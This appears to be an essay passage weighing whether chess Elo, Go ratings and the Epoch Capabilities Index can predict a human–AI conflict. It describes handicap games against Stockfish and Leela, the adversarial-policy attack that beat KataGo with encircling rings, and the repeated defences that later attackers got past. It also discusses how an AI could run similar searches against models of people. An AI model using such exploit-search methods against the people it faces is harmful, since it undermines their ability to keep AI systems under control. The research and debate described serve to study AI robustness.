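The winning plan was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count (a pawn is 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9), each side starts with 39 points, and Stockfish without its queen has 30. If the players then exchange all their knights and bishops, the count is 27 to 18, so the lead grows from 30 to 50 per cent. Exchanges also leave the engine with fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook helps less than one would expect from its 5 points because it sits in the corner for much of the game.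 In effect, titotal played the opening on equal terms, and by the time the extra rook could be used, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

Piece handicaps can't be reliably converted into Elo, because the value of a piece in rating points depends on how strong the players are. Two bishops brought titotal level with an engine rated 2449 points higher, but they wouldn't necessarily make up the same gap between other players. The post by titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on handicap chess for years. Kaufman values a knight at around 1,000 points when the player receiving it is near the level of international master, the title below grandmaster. In his experience, he can give a knight at about 2400 to a student at about 1800, which makes it worth 600 points there. An 1800 player can give one to a 1400 player, and a 1400 player to an 1100 player. Between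 average eight-year-olds, a knight is worth perhaps 50 points, because weak players lose pieces by accident so often that one more or less at the start hardly matters.

The value of a piece therefore depends on whether its owner can use it. Humanity's larger resources should likewise count for a great deal against an AI if people are as good at handling a real conflict as a master is at chess, but they may count for little if people are closer to the eight-year-old.

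Kaufman's figures also make titotal's result look odd. If a knight is worth about 300 rating points to an 1100 player, two bishops might be worth 700. With that handicap, titotal should be evenly matched with a player rated about 1800, but Stockfish's rating is almost double that. Four games are a small sample, but luck can't plausibly explain a gap of well over a thousand points. Stockfish probably plays far below its rating when it starts two bishops down.

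### An engine trained to play from behind

Several people who replied to titotal gave a reason why it would. Stockfish picks its moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply. When it is a queen down, every line loses against best play, so it tends to pick whichever loses most slowly. A human expert giving odds to a beginner instead keeps the position complicated and waits for mistakes.

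Leela's developers had the same trouble at first. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the ordinary networks got worse quickly as more pieces were removed, and were worst without their bishops. They seemed to play as though the bishops were still on the board, and neglected the resulting pawn weaknesses. Something similar may explain titotal's most surprising score, which also came with the bishops missing, although Stockfish is a different program.

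To fix this, the developers fine-tuned the network on games at knight odds between the existing version of Leela and another engine that imitated strong human players, as Marcogio9 explains. Leela learned which problems people tend to get wrong. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara scored 7 points out of 10 at knight odds against the earlier version. In December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, scored 4.5 out of 14 against the fine-tuned one. By the Elo formula, that is an improvement of about 280 points for Leela, though the matches were short and the time limits varied.

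The bots at larger handicaps have improved as well. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the first queen-odds version at about 1800 on Lichess at moderately fast time limits. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that by December 2025 a person needed to be nearly an international master to break even with the bot at blitz. titotal's nine wins out of ten at queen odds therefore apply only to Stockfish. An 1100 player would lose nearly every blitz game against this Leela at the same odds.

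Most of the results against well-known players come from Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers and has an obvious interest in their doing well, but the games are public. Kaufman reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, won his first game at knight odds and then none of the next fifteen. Other players in the world's top fifty had scored 4 per cent against the same version in 80 games. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Nakamura lost again at rook odds. The results of two more matches in the table come from Kaufman's messages in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

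| Leela's handicap | Human player's time | Opponent | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana, then world no. 2 | 8.5–0.5 |
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | 14–2 |
| Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin | 3.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 44.5–14.5 |
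| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Titled players in Jerusalem | 11.5–5.5 |
| Queen, for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong | 14–20 |

The Jerusalem games, in November 2025, are probably the best evidence. The players competed for prize money and sat together in a chess club, which ruled out cheating. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once. In the 31 games at rook odds, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Stockfish scored the accuracy of the players' moves. Everyone who beat Leela scored at least 97 per cent, and some players who scored 90 to 92 per cent lost.

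The most recent test, in March 2026, was larger. Leela started each game without its queen, and its opponent started without a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the time limit in the table, with a $300 prize for the first strong player to finish ahead over 30 games in a row. Only Xiong did so, and he had a losing record on his first day.

The time people have to think makes a large difference. At rook odds, Leela performed like a 2909 player at blitz and like a 2321 player at the slow time limit, although it moved quickly in both cases. The developers think this 588-point gap would usually be closer to 500 than 600, so handicap play seems to widen it. An extra rook is enough for a player rated about 2400 to match Leela with ninety minutes, but not enough for one of the world's fifty best players with three. Speed of thought, which Yudkowsky and Soares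 claim as one of an AI's advantages, is worth more than a rook, at least in chess.

The two measures of the gap roughly agree. Leela's developers estimate that, at the slow time limit, a player rated about 2600 would break even against it with an extra knight. If a knight is worth 1,000 points at that level, Leela's strength is about 3600, which is close to the ratings that engines get from playing one another. I am cautious about this agreement because the 1,000-point figure, which is Kaufman's, is not independent of those ratings.

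It can hardly be independent. No person is 1,000 points stronger than an international master, so the figure must come at least partly from games with engines.

titotal's general claim survives all this. Some handicap is too large for any amount of skill, and Benjamin and Xiong both won their matches. Even near-beginners can find a handicap that works. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess, beat Leela on about the ninth attempt when it started without both bishops and both knights. But titotal's numbers put the threshold in the wrong place by a wide margin, because they came from a machine that was not trying to exploit its opponent.

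Experts misjudged the threshold too, even though the rules had not changed and people had centuries of experience of giving odds. Leela's developers say that for decades everyone thought it obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer at slow chess. Players still disagree about where the limit lies. In *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, a forum discussion from October 2025, Uri Blass reports that Kaufman and others expect Leela to beat top players at rook odds in slow games one day. Blass guesses that the limit is somewhere between two pawns and a knight, partly because people would learn from the first match and do better in the second. Xiong's recovery after a bad first day gives that some support, but people could not learn this way in a conflict they could lose only once.

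### Positions that people judge better

Besides being weak at handicap play, Stockfish misjudges fortresses, positions in which the side with less material has a barrier that the other side cannot break. In the example from *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence*, White has extra pieces and can move the rooks wherever it likes, but Black can decline to capture them and shuffle the king back and forth for ever. Someone who has just learned the rules can see that this is a draw. Stockfish evaluates it as a clear win for White, and Leela does no better. Stockfish relies on searching many moves ahead, and the search finds nothing wrong until it reaches the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

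According to a reply to the post, the developers have left this alone because every change to Stockfish must pass a long series of test games that the program plays against itself. Fortresses are so rare that the weakness loses Stockfish almost no points, and code to detect them has not added enough strength to justify the complication. A rating is an average over the positions that actually arise, so a player can have a very high rating and still play very badly in positions that seldom come up.

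An opponent would also find it hard to exploit such a blind spot deliberately, because the stronger player's moves help determine which positions arise.

A weak player who aimed for draws did surprisingly well against the bot that Nakamura played at rook odds. In a forum discussion of Nakamura's match, a member who plays as Catecan, with a Lichess rating of 2082, describes fourteen games against the same bot, also with an extra rook. Catecan locked the pawns together, moved the king between two squares for dozens of moves, and drew five games without winning any. That made 2.5 points, compared with 4.5 for Nakamura, who is a vastly better player. The extra rook and the bot's settings explain part of this result, since the bot will generally accept a repetition while it is still far behind.

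In a conflict with an AI, humanity might be content with a draw, which would mean holding a position the AI could not break. Chess players call such a position a fortress. In chess it only has to hold until the fifty-move rule ends the game, but a real fortress would have to hold for as long as the AI kept looking for a way in. The weaker side can also win by exploiting some blind spots, as people did when they found a way to beat a Go program with a superhuman rating.

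## A Go program with a superhuman rating that people beat

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers set out to beat it in 2022. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and the amount of searching is measured in "visits". *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) puts its rating at about 4500 with 512 visits per move, against 3845 for the best human player. With that rating gap, the Elo formula predicts that the human would score about one point in 44 games.

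They then trained another program that won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting that makes KataGo even stronger. The new program was bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on the public server KGS it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

### How the researchers found the weakness

The attacking program trained against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers let it run that network on any position but did not let it see the network's weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, with more search, as the attacker's win rate rose.

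The first weakness the attacker found was almost a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games this way when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The trick never worked again, and they repeated the training.

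This time the attacker places a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played for a few months might have found the moves that save the ring.

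More search helped KataGo surprisingly little. The attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo had ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost, each at the last point where it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to do the same thing unaided. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's website, ranks Pelrine at 6 dan, an expert level, so the description "strong amateur" in Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* is true but understated. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then on KGS, a version of KataGo run by somebody else. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.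 A human professional with that advantage would practically never lose to anyone, so measuring the gap by handicap would have shown the human ahead of the bot.

### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired KataGo, and the attacker won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

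Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The second tested Wu's suggestion that KataGo misjudges large rings because its network is convolutional and so processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. They trained a new program around a vision transformer, which doesn't have this restriction, and it reached roughly the level of the best humans. They trained or retrained an attacker for each program below.

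| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 per cent comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*. The rows are not a clean record of progress, because the researchers gave the attackers different amounts of training. But every defence failed against a new attacker, which nearly always used another kind of ring. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, whereas KataGo seems to have to learn each one separately. One attacker found an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones. That attacker won 91 per cent of games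 against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but did worse against deeper search.

The latest network these figures cover is from May 2024. Wu had kept adding positions from the newest attacks to KataGo's training, so later versions may be harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, and they think that training against enough different attacks might eventually fix the vulnerability.

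They also propose measuring robustness by how much computation someone needs to train an opponent that wins. In 2022 an attacker trained with 7.6 per cent as much computation as KataGo won 94 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Against the version that had been through nine rounds, a new attacker trained with just under 5 per cent as much won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The defence had therefore made KataGo harder to attack, which its rating would not have reflected. The measure is limited because someone may always invent an attack that needs less computation.

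### Why one number cannot express a cycle

KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and novices beat the attacker. No list of ratings can describe this, because the player with the highest rating must be the favourite against everyone else. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* that Elo gives all three moves the same rating and predicts an even result for each pair, although one move always beats the other.

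In a cycle, a player's rating also depends on the choice of opponents. If the attacker played only KataGo, its 97 per cent win rate would give it a rating more than 600 points above KataGo's, and it would rank as by far the best player in the world. On KGS it played the public and got the rank of a novice. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever the true winning chances do not fit Elo's model exactly, at least two schedules of games lead to different final ratings, even with unlimited games and players whose ability never changes.

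How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that the games people enjoy are typically shaped like a spinning top, where height is how good a strategy is and width is how many cycles there are at that level. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, and widest in the middle, where many styles have different strengths and weaknesses. It narrows again near perfect play, where results depend mostly on skill.

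"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the opening, each player places stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identification number. Each player then reads the other's number, looks up in a shared table which of them should win, and plays accordingly. The table can assign wins in any pattern, including an enormous cycle. Nobody plays Go like this, so the proof shows only that the rules allow such cycles. The evidence for the spinning top comes from experiments with about a thousand computer players per game, and the Go experiments used a 3-by-3 board.

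Wang and colleagues see their result as evidence against this picture, because KataGo is very strong and is still part of a cycle with novices. The picture could still be right if KataGo is much further from perfect play than it appears. "Superhuman" only means that it plays better than people, who may be far from perfect play themselves.

### Ratings can mislead without any cycle

Suppose A beats B 55 per cent of the time and B beats C 52 per cent of the time. Elo converts these results into leads of 35 and 14 points, which total 49 and imply that A beats C about 57 per cent of the time. But the true figure could be 90 per cent. Elo would then be wrong because it assumes that leads can be added, even though there is no cycle: A is better than B, and both are better than C.

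Having A and C play each other does not solve the problem. If all three pairs play equally often, the best-fitting ratings predict 67 per cent for A against B, 64 for B against C and 78 for A against C, all of which are wrong. Lanctot and colleagues, who devised the example, show that the predictions also depend on the mix of players. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo's prediction for A against C falls to 63 per cent.

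Elo can even rank players in the wrong order. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a case like this one. Alice beats both Ben and Carla 55 per cent of the time, while Ben beats Carla 95 per cent of the time. If each pair plays 100 games, Ben wins 140 in total and Alice 110, so Elo ranks Ben first, although Alice is the favourite against him. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2023) proves that rescaling the win rates before computing the ratings always restores the right order when there are no cycles or ties. The proof guarantees that the ratings show who is the favourite, but not how big the advantage is.

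As a remedy, Bertrand and colleagues suggest giving each player two numbers, strength and consistency. They multiply the difference in strength by both players' consistency and then apply Elo's curve. This fits the example of A, B and C exactly if A is 273 points stronger than B, B is 109 points stronger than C, and A and C have a consistency of 1 but B only about 0.13. The 382 points between A and C then count in full and give A a 90 per cent chance of beating C. B is erratic, so B's games reveal little about either player's strength, and any lead in them shrinks to about an eighth of its size.

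Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million games between strong chess players on Lichess and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Among pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, they found no sign of cycles. StarCraft was also mostly transitive, but less so than chess, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times. They also hid a fifth of the results in tables of games between computer players. Their method generally predicted the hidden results better than Elo did, especially in games known for cycles, such as simplified poker.

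This supports chess ratings, at least among people who play each other regularly, although Lanctot and colleagues cite another analysis that did find cycles in human chess. More importantly, the players in these databases were trying to play well against everyone they met. Records of ordinary Go games would have looked just as orderly before 2022, because nobody in them was playing like Wang and colleagues' attacker.

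Errors also build up when an estimate passes through several opponents. Wang and colleagues tried to rate a copy of another self-taught program, AlphaZero, which had never played a human. They worked upwards from weaker programs with known ratings and got 3174, 3419 or 3813, depending on where they started. The lowest figure would put it around 300th in the world and the highest almost level with the best human. Their figure of 4500 for KataGo comes from a similar chain, and they acknowledge that it assumes transitivity.

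### A fatal weakness, and what it took to find it

On one reading, these results undermine the argument from chess that humans would lose to a superhuman AI. KataGo's rating fairly summarized its games, yet anyone who relied on it would have predicted the wrong winner in nearly all of Pelrine's. If a program can be rated hundreds of points above every human and still lose to a trick that a beginner could stop, then a large measured gap does not guarantee victory over a specially prepared opponent.

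Beating KataGo took extraordinary preparation, however. The attacking program played about a million training games, with no limit on how many it could lose. KataGo stayed unchanged throughout, and the bot on KGS did not learn from its defeats. An AI in a real conflict might adapt after the first surprise. People might never have found the weakness without the computer search. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited it.

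Some of these conditions might still hold for a more general AI. Its developers could test copies of it as often as they liked before any conflict began, although this would help only if the copies behaved in tests as they would in a conflict. People might not even need access to the system they were facing, because systems trained in similar ways may share weaknesses, and practising on one could prepare people for another. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a different Go program, at 100,000 visits, and other players have used rings against FineArt, whose code is not public. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play, or from deep learning generally.

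An AI could use the same method against people if it has a good enough model of them, like the imitation of strong humans that Leela trained against. Which side gains more from such searches depends on whether each can simulate the other and how much computation that takes, which a rating doesn't measure.

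## The Epoch Capabilities Index, one number for AI models

Language models seldom play against each other, so researchers mostly compare them by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Any one benchmark soon stops being useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, points out that a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one when both score 0 per cent, or a good model from an excellent one when both score 100. Models improve so quickly that their scores soon move from one extreme to the other. With researchers from Google DeepMind, Epoch developed a way to combine about 40 benchmarks into one scale covering about 200 models. This scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives each model a single number, like a chess player's rating.

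### From a table of scores to one number

The data form a table with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark, and a score between 0 and 1 in each cell. Many cells are empty, because nobody runs every old model on every new benchmark. Epoch looks for a small set of numbers that would reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible. Each model gets one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them with this equation:

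expected score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The equation comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together, even when the test-takers took different exams. Elo's formula has the same form, with the opponent's rating in place of the difficulty.

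We can calculate a model's capability from its score by solving the equation for *C*. If the slope is 1, *C* − *D* is the natural logarithm of the marks gained divided by the marks lost. For a model that scores 88 per cent, this ratio is 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3. Its logarithm is about 2, so the model is about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. For a model that scores 27 per cent, the ratio is 0.27/0.73, or about 0.37, and its logarithm is about −1, so the two models are about 3 units apart.

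The same arithmetic can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark, a middling model scores 88 per cent on the easy one and 27 per cent on a hard one, and a new model scores 88 per cent on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the middling model is 2 units above the old model, the hard benchmark is 1 unit above the middling model, and the new model is 2 units above the hard benchmark. The new model is therefore 5 units above the old one. The equation also predicts the missing scores: about 5 per cent for the old model on the hard benchmark and about 99 per cent for the new model on the easy one. Chess ratings compare players through common opponents in the same way, and in both cases an error in one comparison carries over to the next.

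Real benchmarks have different slopes. Epoch illustrates this with WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the published scale.

| Model's index value | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

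Raising a model's score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI separates similar models well but covers only a narrow range of ability.

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them all at once. It starts by treating a wide range of capabilities and difficulties as equally likely, then finds which combinations fit the scores, allowing some benchmarks to be noisier than others. This gives a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes the average and a 90 per cent interval. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to be included. The calculation uses no information about a model's release date, developer or training, so any link between these and the index comes from the scores.

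The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. On an earlier version of the index, GPT-5 had a value of 2.7. Epoch AI's *FAQ* therefore warns that a value means nothing by itself and is useful only for comparing models.

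### The values in late 2026

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Lee ranked it first on the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By 23 October, Fable 5.1 was at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which were tied for first (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 11 November, Epoch's newsletter gave the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. A few days later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

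Since Lee's comparison, Fable 5.1's score had risen by two points and GPT-6 Astra's by three, presumably because Epoch re-estimates all the scores as new results come in. The models' order and the distance between them hardly changed. But the new record was only five points above the old one, and a shift of two or three points is about half of that.

### How much one number captures

A single number computed from a model's benchmark scores is informative only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the others, and they do. When Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, the median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

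Principal component analysis is a more thorough check. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation among models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance. The twelve benchmarks that dominate it all have positive weights, between 0.19 and 0.30, so it is roughly a plain average.

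The second component is barely larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weights to tasks in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to some tests of vision and difficult mathematics. This mixture puzzled the analyst until a colleague recognised it as Claude's pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

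This analysis had to fill the empty cells with estimates from the five most similar models, which may make the table look more orderly than a complete one would. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, avoided the problem by basing the main results on complete rows only. The data came from a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as of July 2026. It had 421 model configurations (each a model at one setting of reasoning effort) with scores on most of twelve benchmarks, but only 96 had all twelve scores. The first component carried 79.4 per cent of the variance. If the benchmarks had been unrelated, each component would have carried roughly 8 per cent. The second component carried slightly less than that, well below the level Zhu required to rule out chance.

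So a single number summarizes well how these models differ on these benchmarks. It is harder to say what the number measures, or whether the small share of the variation it leaves out matters.

### What the remainder contains

Zhu tested whether the remainder helps to predict benchmark scores. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or the use of software tools. Zhu hid each of these in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, using either their average or three separate factors. The average explained 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81 per cent. The gain was small but too consistent to put down to chance, and the other eight benchmarks showed a similar gain. These results came from linear methods. With decision-tree methods, which predicted less accurately, the average did better than the three factors.

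The usual statistical rules supported only one factor in Zhu's data, so the count of three was a choice. Zhu notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models, while Maimon and colleagues, using a more generous rule, found eight among 60. There is probably no correct count. It is more useful to measure how much each added factor improves predictions, and in Zhu's data the improvement is small.

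Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (*AI Cartography*, 2026) reached a compatible result by analyzing individual questions instead of total scores. They compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models with public weights. The best one combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. Its average error on answers held back from the analysis was 0.21, against 0.23 for a general factor alone. They also found that as models grow, they can improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another, which a single number cannot show. Many of the models are modified copies of a few originals, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

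The general factor may partly measure model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed many scores from public models and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between Kearns's tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several distinct capabilities, and those capabilities and measurement error influence the scores. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted unseen tests better than an existing method, which uses principal component analysis to condense benchmark scores into a few numbers and then uses those to forecast performance on new tasks.

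Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. A curve based on release date alone accounted for half the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. With 96 configurations, however, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no drop at all.

Larger and newer models really are better, but size and date still affect what the correlations mean. Among children aged four to sixteen, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated, and a single factor, mostly age, would describe both quite well. This does not imply that a child who grew faster would learn more words, or that tall adults know more words than short ones.

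*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations of this kind. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, but it is not conclusive, because training on that data might also improve other abilities.

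The difference matters for Chalmers's argument, which depends on growth in one capacity, such as programming, bringing growth in others that people care about. The index alone doesn't confirm that this happens. In a contingent world, abilities rise together because developers improve each one separately, and an ability that nobody trains or tests could lag far behind.

### Whether equal steps are equal

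Epoch regards the index as linear, so in theory, according to its *FAQ*, a jump of 10 points should be equally "impressive" wherever it occurs. Gregory Lewis disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, while accepting that the index puts models in roughly the right order. Lewis argues that the scores determine only this order, and that the distances between models come from the logistic curve. If three models score 27, 50 and 88 per cent, the first gap is 1 unit and the second is 2 units only because Epoch chose that curve.

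We can test this by replacing the curve and measuring the same gaps again.

| Assumed curve | Gap from 27% to 50% | Gap from 50% to 88% | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Cumulative normal distribution | 0.61 | 1.17 | 1.9 |
| 1 − e^(−e^*x*), which reaches 100% abruptly | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| e^(−e^(−*x*)), which reaches 100% slowly | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |

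The units differ between rows, so only the last column can be compared across them. The order is the same for every curve. The two symmetrical curves also give nearly the same relative distances, but the lopsided ones do not. The second gap is 1.4 to 2.7 times the first, depending on the curve.

When the same models take several benchmarks, their scores can help to choose between curves. If the logistic curve is right and all slopes are 1, two models that score 50 and 73 per cent on one benchmark should score 88 and 95 per cent on another that is 2 units easier. Other scores would count against the logistic curve if all benchmarks share the same curve shape, shifted or stretched for each one. Lewis doubts that they share one, and says that real benchmarks follow the S-shape only approximately. Epoch AI publishes the fitted curves over the observed scores, so readers can judge the fit.

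Without that assumption, benchmark results can't determine the distances between scores on the index. Epoch could publish 10^(index/20) in place of the index and rewrite each benchmark's formula to match, without changing any expected benchmark score. On the present index, the step from 130 to 150 equals the step from 150 to 170, but on the new scale the second step would be ten times as large as the first.

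Chess ratings allow the same trick, as Felten pointed out, but a given difference in Elo always corresponds to the same odds, whereas the meaning of a difference on the index depends on the benchmark, because the slopes vary. A ten-point increase multiplies the ratio of marks gained to marks lost by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Lewis suggests that using benchmarks with identical slopes could restore a fixed meaning, though only as the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly.

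In practice, the choice of curve matters less than this might suggest. Lewis calls it a relatively minor problem and reports that the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks, so a chart of progress would look much the same with ranks in place of index values. Because ranks contain no distances, a smooth chart is therefore poor evidence that the index gets the distances between models right. When Zhu used only the order of the scores, the main factor's share of the common variation rose from 74.5 to 94.5 per cent. The evidence for one dimension is therefore good evidence for a ranking, and it doesn't depend on the spacing between scores.

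Lewis is more worried about the benchmarks. If progress were measured by rank, a company could make it look a hundred times greater by splitting one large upgrade into a hundred small releases. Something similar could happen to the index if people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. The equation's slopes are supposed to correct for this, but the correction depends on the assumed curve. The index showed progress speeding up in mid-2024. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and that many of them test the step-by-step reasoning at which newer models excel. This could have made progress appear to accelerate, although Lewis describes the evidence as far from conclusive.

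The equation is also hard to fit because there is little data. A test of human ability may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people. The index uses about 50 benchmarks and about 200 models, with only one score per model on each benchmark, and many of those scores are missing.

This matters because Epoch AI hopes to use the method as an early warning that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which should make the scores accelerate. In simulated data, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. A simulation can show that the method works when benchmarks follow the assumed curve, but not that real benchmarks follow it. The index could still be useful for this purpose despite Lewis's objection, because a sudden enough change would probably be visible on any reasonable scale, but a moderate change could come from the models, the tests or the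 assumed curve.

### A general factor among models and a contest with people

Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 on a mathematics test and 5, 10 and 15 on a negotiation test. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one dimension explains all the differences between the models. Suppose a person then scores 30 in mathematics and 80 in negotiation. The best model has twice the person's score in mathematics but less than a fifth of the person's score in negotiation. If the pattern continued, a model that scored 100 in mathematics would score only 25 in negotiation.

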